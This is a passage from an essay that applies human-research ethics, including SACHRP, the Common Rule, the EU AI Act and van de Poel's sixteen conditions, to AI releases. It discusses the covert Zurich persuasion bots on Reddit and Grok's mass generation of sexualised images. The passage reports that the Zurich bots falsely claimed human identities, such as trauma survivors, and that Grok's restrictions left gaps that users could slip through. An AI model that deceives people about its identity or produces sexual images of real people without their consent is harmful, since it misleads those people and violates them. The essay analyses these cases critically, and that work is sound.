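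SACHRP did not ask boards to obtain third parties' consent. A board may consider how to inform them, or may decide that doing so is impractical or would harm a subject. The committee accepted the part of premise 4 about review but left out the part about consent.

It also limited the review to third-party risks that are greater than minimal, reasonably foreseeable, and a direct result of the study. If a subject infects a relative, for example, the board should count the infection but not a rare reaction the relative has to the drug used to treat it.

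The limit to risks above minimal could exclude many AI releases for the wrong reason. If we take Durbin's figure at face value, and each of 50 volunteers in a trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of infecting a partner, the chance that any partner is infected is about 5%. If a chatbot gives each of a billion non-users a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing their savings, about a thousand people will lose them each year, but the added risk to each person is smaller than the ordinary risk of fraud. Boards that applied the limit to each person separately would review the trial, because a partner might lose a pregnancy, but not the chatbot. As Eyal pointed out at the workshop, the more third parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be harmed.

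Foreseeability raises a different problem. SACHRP treats a risk as unforeseeable if it has not occurred before and nobody could predict it from earlier work, even if it later turns out to be common. A company that releases a system to discover unknown forms of misuse is looking for such risks. It can foresee that some people will misuse the system but may not know how.

The requirement that the harm be direct excludes less than it seems to. One of SACHRP's own examples is HIV research in which subjects overestimate their protection, take more sexual risks and infect their partners. The committee wants boards to consider this harm even though it depends on the subjects' choices. That weakens the argument a company might make that fraud is not a direct harm of its release because the scammer chose to commit it.

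Researchers seeking a cure for HIV already plan for such choices. They have to interrupt the standard treatment to see whether a new one works, and if the virus returns, a participant can infect others. Donn Colby, a physician who works on such trials, told the workshop that researchers cannot control what participants do once they go home. They therefore exclude people who seem unlikely to follow the rules, counsel the others at every visit, and offer their partners preventive medicine or a referral for it. Even so, Colby knew of two cases in which participants infected regular partners who had already received counselling. An AI company can vet its customers in much the same way, but it can seldom do anything for the people those customers might target.

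This is partly because the company does not know who those people are. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thought boards should consider only identifiable third parties, because decisions about everyone else start to resemble public policy. Shah disagreed, and Colby gave a practical reason for disagreeing. If participants infect casual partners whom the researchers have never met, nobody is likely to notice. Considering only identifiable people would then leave out those whom researchers are least able to warn or help.

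*Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* mentions a stronger view, that researchers must seek consent from any third party they can identify. They could at least do this for a volunteer's partner. But it raises the question of whether the partner may forbid the volunteer to take part, which Fernandez Lynch considered one of the hardest questions in this area.

Hausman (2007) doubts that IRBs should address third-party risks at all, but *Third-Party Risks in Research* begins with a case that seems to suggest they should. A board at the University of Wisconsin had to decide whether surgeons could use a monkey's liver to keep a dying patient alive until a human one became available. The operation could hardly make the patient's prospects worse, but it might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board members confined themselves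 to the patient's interests only after hearing that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

Hausman still argues against making boards responsible for protecting third parties. That protection requires general policies, and separate boards have no way to make them or coordinate their decisions. Boards that also had to protect third parties might protect subjects less well, and might judge both groups by the same criteria even though only the subjects have consented. Finally, research can endanger third parties even when it has no human subjects, as in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, where developers were studying models rather than people.

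Hausman would rather have representative institutions set the rules, because people at risk should have some say in what happens. This is close to van de Poel's demand for approval by a democratic body. At the 2021 workshop, however, Hausman acknowledged that there was no obvious alternative to IRBs and asked what other institution could do the job. Resnik feared that if the boards refused, the institutions' lawyers and risk managers would take over and try to protect the institution above all else. In an AI company without an ethics board, lawyers and risk managers may already be making these decisions.

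### Does a developer use the victims of misuse?

The company in the earlier example releases a model after announcing that it wants to find out how people will misuse it. If the side-effect argument covers the victims of that misuse, the company may not need their consent. At first sight, the argument applies less well to the company than to the Zika researchers, because the company wants to observe misuse, which has victims, while the researchers were not trying to find out whether their volunteers would infect anybody.

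But the company may observe only the attempt. Suppose it records every request and blocks those it recognises as fraudulent. A user asks for 500 messages that imitate a bank, and the filter blocks the request. Staff learn what the user was trying to do, and would learn the same thing if all 500 addresses the messages were meant for were fake. Some other requests will get past the filter, and the people who receive those messages may lose money, but the company learns nothing it needed to know from their losses. These victims are in the same position as the neighbour with the mosquitoes.

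Suppose instead that the company lets anyone download the model and cannot see what people ask it to do. It has to learn from police reports, news stories and complaints, so its evidence is the losses themselves. The company is then using the public, even if it hopes that nobody loses money. Researchers who test a new drug also hope that nobody falls ill, but they still use their subjects, because their method is to expose people to the drug and see what happens to them. The company does the same to the public. If Walen is right about unwilling subjects, it normally needs consent before it imposes any substantial risk in this way.

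The test is whether the developer could learn as much if every target were a dummy. It does not matter whether staff discover the misuse before or after somebody gets hurt. The case of the extortionist who used Claude Code therefore fits the first variant, although it resembles the second because Anthropic caught the criminal only after the attacks. Anthropic could study how the criminal had used its product, and would have learned nearly as much if the hospitals' defences had held. OpenAI's early discoveries about spam and GPT-3 also came largely from watching its customers, so they belong mostly with the first variant.

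Uber's road tests are harder to classify. The company did not want Elaine Herzberg to die. But one reason to test a car on public roads is to see how it copes with the people on them, so the presence of people like her served the test. Uber could have learned something from using a dummy on a closed track, but not how the car handled pedestrians who behave as they please.

The distinction between using people and exposing them to risk depends heavily on the developer's aims, which creates a difficulty. Accident investigators learned a great deal from Herzberg's death, but nobody would accuse them of using her, because they did not put her at risk in order to learn. Similarly, a company that releases a model purely to win market share, and later learns of the resulting crimes from the news, has exposed the victims to risk but has not used them. A company would therefore seem to need people's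 consent if it wants to learn from the harm it causes, but not if it doesn't care about that harm.

Frowe's view partly answers this, because the careless company must still show that the expected gains justify the risk, and it can't count lessons among those gains. But the company could pass that test with a useful enough product and still treat its victims with less concern than the curious company does. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has reason to doubt that the difference between using people and harming them as a side effect can settle who must consent.

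The distinction is also awkward for OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt, because people adapt partly by encountering the technology. Someone who has fallen for a few fake photographs will look more carefully at the next one. If gradual release is supposed to work this way, then exposing third parties is the method, and a dummy could not take their place. The company could reply that it exposes them for their own good, as a doctor does when giving a vaccine, but a doctor asks for an adult's consent first.

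### Whose gains could justify the risk

A company that has not used its victims must still meet Frowe's condition that the gains justify the risk. The Zika panel's second reason for holding back the trial was that nobody could be confident it would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the danger to subjects and bystanders. Two panel members, Franklin Miller and Anne Lyerly, explain this in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika*. Other vaccine studies were already under way, and according to OHRP, their sponsors did not plan to wait for the infection trial's results.

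The same question applies to AI developers. A developer that will launch its next model on schedule whatever it learns from the current one cannot claim much credit for the learning. OpenAI made changes because of what it learned from GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether those lessons ever delayed a release long enough to matter.

The company's revenue is the weakest potential justification for the risk. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, an essay in research ethics, argues that satisfying ordinary economic preferences cannot justify workplace hazards. It also argues that exposing someone to a serious health risk can be unethical even if the person is paid and gives informed consent. This view is demanding, since many people do dangerous work to supply things that others merely want to buy. It also concerns physical danger, whereas many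 victims of AI misuse lose money. But if profit cannot justify a serious risk to a worker who accepts it for pay, it can hardly justify the same risk to a stranger who gets nothing.

The benefits to users are a more serious candidate for justifying the risk to third parties. People use chatbots to write code and to understand their medical results, and Frowe's view allows researchers to expose one person to risk for the sake of others. Herington would also ask how the benefits and risks are distributed, because the risks of research often fall on people who are already badly off while the benefits go to people who are doing well. Frowe also considers whether it matters that a bystander could benefit from the trial. A young woman living near a Zika clinic might one day need the vaccine. A pensioner who never uses a chatbot might benefit because her doctor uses one, but she might equally be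 exposed to scams and get no benefit.

The remaining, and seemingly best, justification is that releases teach safety lessons that protect people like the victims. These lessons cannot justify a release if they only prevent harms from the same company's products, just as a factory owner cannot justify a chemical spill by saying that it taught the staff how to spill less next time. Suppose that a release harms 60 people before the company notices the problem, and that the repair then prevents 600 similar harms. If all 600 would have come from the company's own products, it could have prevented all 660 by not releasing them.

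A developer could answer that its product is worth having despite the harm, and that the lessons reduce the harm to outsiders. This is a fair answer, but it relies on the product's usefulness to justify the risk, and the lessons only make the risk easier to justify. To count as a benefit in their own right, the lessons would have to prevent harm from other sources, such as a competitor's model or criminals with older tools. That claim is somewhat plausible for a company that publishes what it learns, but mostly not for one that keeps its findings to itself.

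Frowe's condition also leaves open who should decide whether the gains are large enough. A volunteer can refuse if the researchers exaggerate the value of their trial, but a bystander who has no right to refuse depends entirely on someone else to weigh the gains against the harms correctly. The company will collect a large part of the gains and bear little of the harm, so it is the wrong judge. If the side-effect argument does free developers from asking third parties for consent, those people need independent review more.

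## Which experiments need ethics review, and where AI releases fall

The United States has independent committees that review experiments on people, but an AI company can release a product to hundreds of millions of users without submitting it to one for review. US rules don't cover such releases, for several separate reasons. A legislature could remove the first reason quite easily, but third parties would gain little unless it also dealt with the others.

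### Four tests in the US rules

The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), works as a series of tests. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026) shows the same sections in force in June 2026.

The first test is who pays for the work or controls it. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. A company that trains a model with its investors' money and sells it to the public is therefore not covered, whether or not the release is an experiment. Private funding alone does not exempt research from ethics review. Drug companies pay for their own trials, but they need a federal agency's approval to sell the drug, so the agency can require ethics review. No federal agency makes ethics review a condition of releasing a chatbot.

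The federal rules allow stricter state laws. Since 2002, Maryland has required all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. If other states did the same, AI companies would lose their easiest argument for exemption, which is that their work isn't federally funded. Whether a release needed review would then depend on the rules' other tests.

The second test is whether the work is research. An ordinary product launch almost certainly isn't, but a release that a company announces as a way to learn about misuse might be. The rule excludes some activities from its definition of research, including public health surveillance, such as watching for a rise in injuries from consumer products. But a public health authority has to authorise the surveillance, so a company that monitors its own chatbot could not normally rely on this exclusion.

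The third test is whether there is a human subject, someone the investigator studies directly or through identifiable private information. Users could qualify if the staff study their conversations, but the recipient of a scam email usually doesn't.

A few third parties do qualify as human subjects, but because researchers study private information that identifies them, rather than because the release could harm them. Suppose a user pastes in a friend's letter about an illness, and staff study the conversation with the names still in it. The friend is then arguably a human subject, although the research threatens little except his privacy. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using the same chatbot is not a subject.

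The rule also exempts some research that does have human subjects. Staff may need no review if they study existing records, record the data without identities, and never contact the people concerned. Brief and harmless interventions on adults can be exempt if the adults agree beforehand, but researchers may deceive them only if they have agreed to that as well. The exemption for consumer testing covers only food, which must either be wholesome and free of additives or have ingredients that regulators consider safe at the level used. The rule has no similar exemption for testing a product of unknown safety.

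If a project reaches a board, the fourth test is whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. The board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This is lopsided, because the board counts the value of the knowledge in the study's favour but has to ignore the harm people may do with it. In a study of how to make chatbots more persuasive, for example, the board would weigh the risks to the volunteers who read the messages, but not the risk that somebody would use the findings to manipulate an election.

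That instruction would not exclude every harm that a release causes to third parties. If the release is the experiment, a fraud that someone commits with the product is an effect of the experiment itself, not of applying its findings. The criteria for approval leave the victim out because they refer only to "risks to subjects". The rule is inconsistent, because it also requires prompt reporting of unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". A third party can therefore count once something has gone wrong. Under SACHRP's recommendations, boards would consider third parties earlier.

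Extending the Common Rule to AI companies would therefore mainly protect their users. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that the rule does not cover even most AI research at universities. Their own university, Stanford, treats a study of an algorithm as research about the algorithm rather than about people, so most of its AI research gets no IRB review.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

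Academics face ethics review when they test AI persuasion on real people. The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit is a useful comparison with a commercial release because the researchers built their bots from commercial models.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the design. Some bots wrote generic arguments. Others wrote personalised ones, after a model had guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A third group used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on forum comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, used a model to rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a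 random delay.

The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, fewer than the about 1,700 comments Sen and colleagues reported. Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the accounts reportedly earned 6 to 12 deltas each.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee. An American board reviewing the study under the Common Rule could have refused approval, and the researchers would have needed its approval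 before making that change.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper disappeared from the web, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

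Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the bots' comments. In 43% of them, the bot claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a lawyer or a trauma survivor. In 46%, it referred to characteristics of the other person or of some social group. The bots were more adversarial than the forum's human commenters and relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience.

The analysis shows which tactics the bots used but not which ones worked. The archive also doesn't record which model or version of the experiment produced each comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether personalisation made a difference. The method would still be useful to a reviewer, because a developer could run the same kind of count on a new model before release, using invented opponents, to measure how often it gives a false identity. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would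 not be enough, and that auditors should also examine how such systems gain credibility.

Their own study needed no ethics approval, since they were analysing public posts by machines.

### Whether the difference is justified

The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A marketing firm could have set up the same bots without consulting an ethics committee. No law required such a committee to consider the release of these models, although their release made the experiment possible.

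This difference arose because review boards grew out of a condition on public funding. That history doesn't justify the difference, because someone deceived by a bot is no better off if a private company paid for the bot.

A better defence is that the researchers deceived people themselves. They chose the forum, deployed bots that posed as rape survivors, and had them argue with particular people. A company that sells a general-purpose model leaves such choices to its customers, most of whom want it for other purposes. And a user who asks a chatbot for the best case against their own opinion knows that a machine is answering. These differences are a good reason to require consent from the people the researchers targeted without requiring a company to get consent from everyone its customers might argue with.

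This defence is a weaker reason for having no review at all, because the company decides what the model will refuse to do, whether it will pose as a human, and how closely to watch its customers. Those decisions affect far more people than one experiment does. The defence also fails if the company's own agents do the posting, as OpenAI's did on the German software wiki.

A product's benefits are a reason for a reviewer to approve its release, but they don't justify skipping the review. That applies even if, as a company could add, the product benefits millions of people, whereas the forum's members got very little from the experiment.

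Unequal rules also encourage people to move work to wherever nobody reviews it. Mollen points out that a company may collect data that academics could not have without consent, and academics may then be free to use it. Facebook's study of moods raised a similar problem, since the academics' review board left the experiment to the company. Mollen discusses a proposal that boards consider harm to communities and society, and that they look at deployment as well as research. But he warns that such reforms will affect only academic research unless companies must meet the same demands.

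### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating trials of AI systems as experiments on people. Article 60 of its AI Act lets a company test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services.

The company must write a testing plan and get approval from a national market surveillance authority, though in some countries the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The company must also register the test in an EU database, where only the authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's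 decisions.

Article 61 requires informed consent from participants. The company must tell them the purpose and expected length of the test, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved.

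Mollen thinks rules like these are useful because they give governments a checkpoint where they can influence what companies test. But he warns that companies may treat ethics as a checklist.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the testing rules but kept the time limit and the consent requirement. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in a further group of products that includes cars and aircraft. The extended rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

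A country that uses Article 60a must keep the rules on consent, withdrawal and duration, and the company must agree a testing plan with the authorities. But the article drops the requirements to register the test in the EU database and to be able to reverse the system's decisions. Dropping the reversibility requirement makes sense for cars, because a collision can't be reversed, but it also allows tests in which mistakes can be permanent. Those tests are the most likely to hurt people who aren't taking part in them.

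Once a system is on the market, the consent rule no longer applies. A company testing its hiring software needs consent from the job applicants who take part, but when it sells the same software to employers, it doesn't need consent from the applicants the software assesses. Instead, the company has other duties meant to protect them. It has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, monitor its performance afterwards and report serious incidents.

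Most of those duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. A system on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. In the meantime, a company that sells a hiring tool without testing it first faces neither the consent rule for tests nor the main duties for high-risk products, so a cautious company that tests first has more rules to follow.

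The testing rules apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover general-purpose chatbots. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office create a regulatory sandbox for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. In a sandbox, a company tries out a system under supervision for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authorities. In Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor doubts that a sandbox for generative AI can be kept separate from the outside world, because so many other applications already depend on the technology.

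The Act does not require consent from third parties. A test subject is someone who takes part in the test, which would not normally include a pedestrian crossing in front of an experimental car. Countries using Article 60a must still ensure a high level of protection for people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company is liable under ordinary law for damage that its test causes.

Another of the 2026 amendments does depend on a third party's consent. It bans companies from selling AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without those people's consent. The ban also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider of a system meant to generate intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

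This kind of consent is possible because the image identifies the person whose permission is needed. It would not work for fraud, because nobody can name the victims in advance. But the ban shows that a law can require a company to take precautions for unknown third parties before it sells a general-purpose product.

### Substitutes for an ethics board

Millar and Heppner would apply three principles from medical research to public tests of AI and robots: informed consent, keeping existing safeguards in place, and reporting adverse events. At a minimum, a company would have to tell people they were in an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner think ordinary licence agreements do not achieve this.

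One example is Tesla, which has long offered customers "beta" driving features, meaning software that still needs testing by a large group of users. By 2023, US reports had linked its automated driving systems to 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal. The figures do not show that the software caused every crash, or that people would have driven better. But they do show why consent from Tesla owners, who can switch the feature off, is not enough, because cyclists on the same road cannot opt out.

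The other two principles are more useful to third parties. Keeping existing safeguards in place protects the cyclist without requiring her consent. Adverse event reports could trigger a halt once harms pass an agreed threshold, but only after someone has been hurt. Millar and Heppner leave open whether industry standards or the law should enforce the principles. They also set economic harms aside to keep their paper manageable, so a pensioner's lost savings would not count.

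Joh (2022), in *Reckless Automation in Policing*, considers technology that police officers use but whose harms fall mostly on other people. In 2012 Chicago's police began scoring people on their risk of being involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including most of the city's Black men in their twenties. The city's inspector general later found the scores unreliable, and the department dropped the programme in 2019. In Detroit, officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him overnight after facial recognition software wrongly linked him to a theft.

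The Chicago programme had $3.8 million in federal funding, so it might have passed the Common Rule's first test. But it would probably have failed the second, because the rule's definition of research excludes information that police collect solely for criminal justice purposes. Joh wants police departments to apply the Belmont principles before they adopt a system, though she does not propose sending the technology to IRBs. Departments would consider whether the community has had a say, whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and whether the burden falls unfairly on some groups.

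This would protect third parties if the police took it seriously, but a department that wants the technology would not be an independent judge. Local governments can provide some independent oversight. Joh cites a count of sixteen US jurisdictions whose laws on police surveillance technology aim to increase openness and democratic control. A city council can do this because most of the people affected live in its city, which is not true of the people affected by a chatbot.

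Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues designed, comes closer to an ethics board for harm to society. Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at the university must describe their project's main risks to society and to groups within it, and explain how they will reduce them. Academics from several disciplines, including history, medicine and philosophy, then review the proposals the institute wants to fund. The institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

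In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about all the large proposals and 29% of the smaller ones. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve affected people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and 100% were willing to go through it again.

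These results suggest that researchers can tolerate this kind of review, but not that it prevents harm. The researchers judged the review's influence on their own work, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. The panel also had less power than an IRB. It could recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but the institute made the final decision. And the panel reviewed research proposals, which may be years away from any product.

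The US measures of 2026 deal with AI companies directly. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary commitment to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing their auditors before those standards are settled.

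New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law mainly addresses catastrophic harm, so a thousand separate frauds would probably not count as a critical incident, even if together they cost their victims millions.

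Illinois will go further. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). But a developer may release several models between audits, so an audit can come too late for the people those models harm.

| Measure | Does it act before release? | Is it independent? | Does it consider third parties? |
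|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on real-world testing | Yes, for high-risk systems that a company chooses to test | Yes, a public authority approves or agrees the plan | Partly, but not through consent |
| Millar and Heppner's principles | Partly; adverse event reports come after harm | They name no reviewer | Yes, but not for financial harm |
| Joh's use of the Belmont principles | Yes, before police adopt a system | Only if an outside body gets involved | Yes, they are her main concern |
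| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Yes, but at the research stage | Partly; the reviewers work at the same university | Yes |
| Auditors under the federal agreement | Possibly | They are outsiders, but the company hires them | Depends on what they examine |
| New York law | The framework can; incident reports cannot | The company writes its own framework | Mainly in catastrophes |
| Illinois audits | Only if the audit happens to come first | Yes, by law | Depends on what the auditors examine |

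An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety framework, but the framework may not cover people who never use the product. Stanford's reviewers could question the research plans themselves, including who might be harmed and who had been left out.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting something they ration internally, such as new staff positions. For an AI developer, the computing power needed to train or run a new model might work better, because no release can happen without it. The reviewers would need the authority to withhold it even if managers objected. Otherwise the company could ignore their advice, just as the Zurich researchers were free to ignore their committee's.

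## Sixteen conditions for experimenting without individual consent, applied to one release

Reviewers who could stop a release would still need criteria for deciding when to do so. Van de Poel proposes sixteen for technologies that society has little experience with. He doubts that individual consent can be obtained from everyone such a technology affects, so he examined the codes of medical research to see what consent and the other rules were meant to protect.

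### From medical codes to technology

He took the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's rules for medical research) and the section of the Common Rule that sets out when review boards may approve a study. He labelled each article with the moral principle behind it, using the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (letting people make their own choices) and justice. Apart from some explanatory passages, nearly every article fitted. A couple also assigned a duty to a particular person, such as the doctor, so he added the label "responsibility". The fit only weakly supports his choice of principles, because ideas as broad as doing good and avoiding harm would cover almost any sensible rule. But the exercise gave him a list of specific duties to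 adapt.

Van de Poel kept some conditions from medical research ethics almost unchanged. The Nuremberg judges allowed an experiment on people only if researchers could not get the knowledge in another way, and he asks the same of a new technology. Where medical codes require a study's benefits to outweigh its risks, he asks only for a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because nobody can weigh risks that are still unknown. A clinical trial also has a qualified experimenter in charge, whereas companies, governments and users all play a part in introducing a technology, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities.

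Three conditions come more from political thought than from medicine. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for changing society through small experiments, and Collingridge argued for keeping technologies easy to alter. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for being able to recover from surprises as well as preventing expected risks.

| Principle | Condition | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first | Nuremberg |
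| | 2. Monitor the data and the risks, while respecting privacy | Helsinki, Common Rule |
| | 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| | 4. Contain the risks as far as is reasonable | All three codes |
| | 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more | Popper |
| | 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology | Collingridge |
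| | 7. Do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises | Wildavsky |
| Beneficence | 8. Have good reason to expect social benefits | Nuremberg |
| | 9. Make clear who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, changes and stops the experiment | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Inform the people affected | All three codes |
| | 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies | Consent rules; Helsinki's ethics committees |
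| | 12. Give the people affected influence over the experiment, from set-up to stopping | Consent rules |
| | 13. Let them withdraw | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further, or make sure they particularly benefit | Common Rule, Helsinki |
| | 15. Share the hazards and benefits fairly | Helsinki |
| | 16. Make harm reversible or, where that is impossible, compensate for it | Helsinki |

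The four conditions on autonomy divide up the functions that consent serves for a patient. People are told about the experiment, a democratic body approves it on everyone's behalf, and each person has some influence over it and can withdraw. Van de Poel relies on influence, withdrawal and the three conditions on justice to prevent a majority from sacrificing a few people. An objector still gets less protection than a patient, because a patient's refusal decides what happens to that patient, while someone who objects to a technology may be outvoted.

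Van de Poel also left out the Declaration of Helsinki's requirements to register a medical study publicly and publish its results, for which he found no equivalent. That is a loss for AI, because companies keep most of what they learn to themselves.

### The Grok images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had an account on X, xAI's social network. In late December 2025 users began asking the account to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31.

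Conger and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, also counted men and children. It classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, and scaled this up to about three million out of 4.6 million.

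The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Vergnolle (2026), who has studied X's compliance with EU law, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence, because chance variation alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the Center counted swimwear as sexual, so some of the images may have been legal. Neither estimate shows how many different people were in the pictures, or how many had agreed. The numbers are still enormous. One of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

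On January 8, X limited the account's image-making to paying users, though Futurism noted that they could still undress people in images. On January 14, X restricted the feature itself and said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described reports from the next morning suggesting that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still get pictures of real people in swimwear. A week later, the account mostly refused requests for bikinis but supplied leotards, and Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had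 not consented. It is unclear who made those findings.

The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It also said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. Taylor Wessing quotes another defence, that Grok refuses illegal requests, that "adversarial hacking" may sometimes produce something unexpected, and that "we fix the bug immediately". This defence describes iterative deployment on a small scale, but it fits the events badly because most of these users had not hacked anything and had asked for the pictures in plain words.

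No regulator in Britain or the EU has ruled on whether X broke the law. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on January 12. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom did find that some unverified accounts could reach pornography, but that problem, which X then fixed, was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the risks "seem to have materialised", and its investigation was still open in early December.

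Asked about Ofcom's work in October, its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator did not know until it investigated what Grok had done with nudification, and that "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

### How the release measures up

The verdicts below concern van de Poel's conditions, not the law.

| Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
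|---|---|---|
| 1. Other means first | Not met | Staff could have tried the same requests on photographs of consenting adults |
| 2. Monitoring | Unknown | The published counts came from outsiders |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | Not met | X could restrict the feature, but took eight days to begin and left gaps |
| 4. Containment | Not met | Users could alter strangers' photographs, and the account published the results |
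| 5. Deliberate scaling | Not met | Output rose fourteenfold after Musk's post |
| 6. Flexibility | Met | X changed the rules twice within a week |
| 7. Resilience | Unknown | The lasting effects, such as women posting fewer photographs, are unclear |
| 8. Expected benefits | Met | Ordinary image editing is useful |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Not met | X emphasised users' responsibility and left Grok out of its risk reports |
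| 10. Information | Not met | Women discovered altered pictures of themselves after Grok had posted them |
| 11. Democratic approval | Not met | Ofcom learned what the feature did by investigating it afterwards |
| 12. Influence | Not met | The people in the pictures could only protest afterwards |
| 13. Withdrawal | Not met | Avoiding Grok did not keep a person's photographs out of it |
| 14. Vulnerable people | Not met | Users obtained sexualised images of children |
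| 15. Fair shares | Not met | Women bore most of the harm, while X gained traffic |
| 16. Reversal or compensation | Unknown | Nobody can recall copied images, and compensation may depend on the courts |

The first verdict is defensible because a tester could have found out in minutes whether the feature would undress a woman in a photo on request, even though tests before release cannot show how often strangers will misuse a system.

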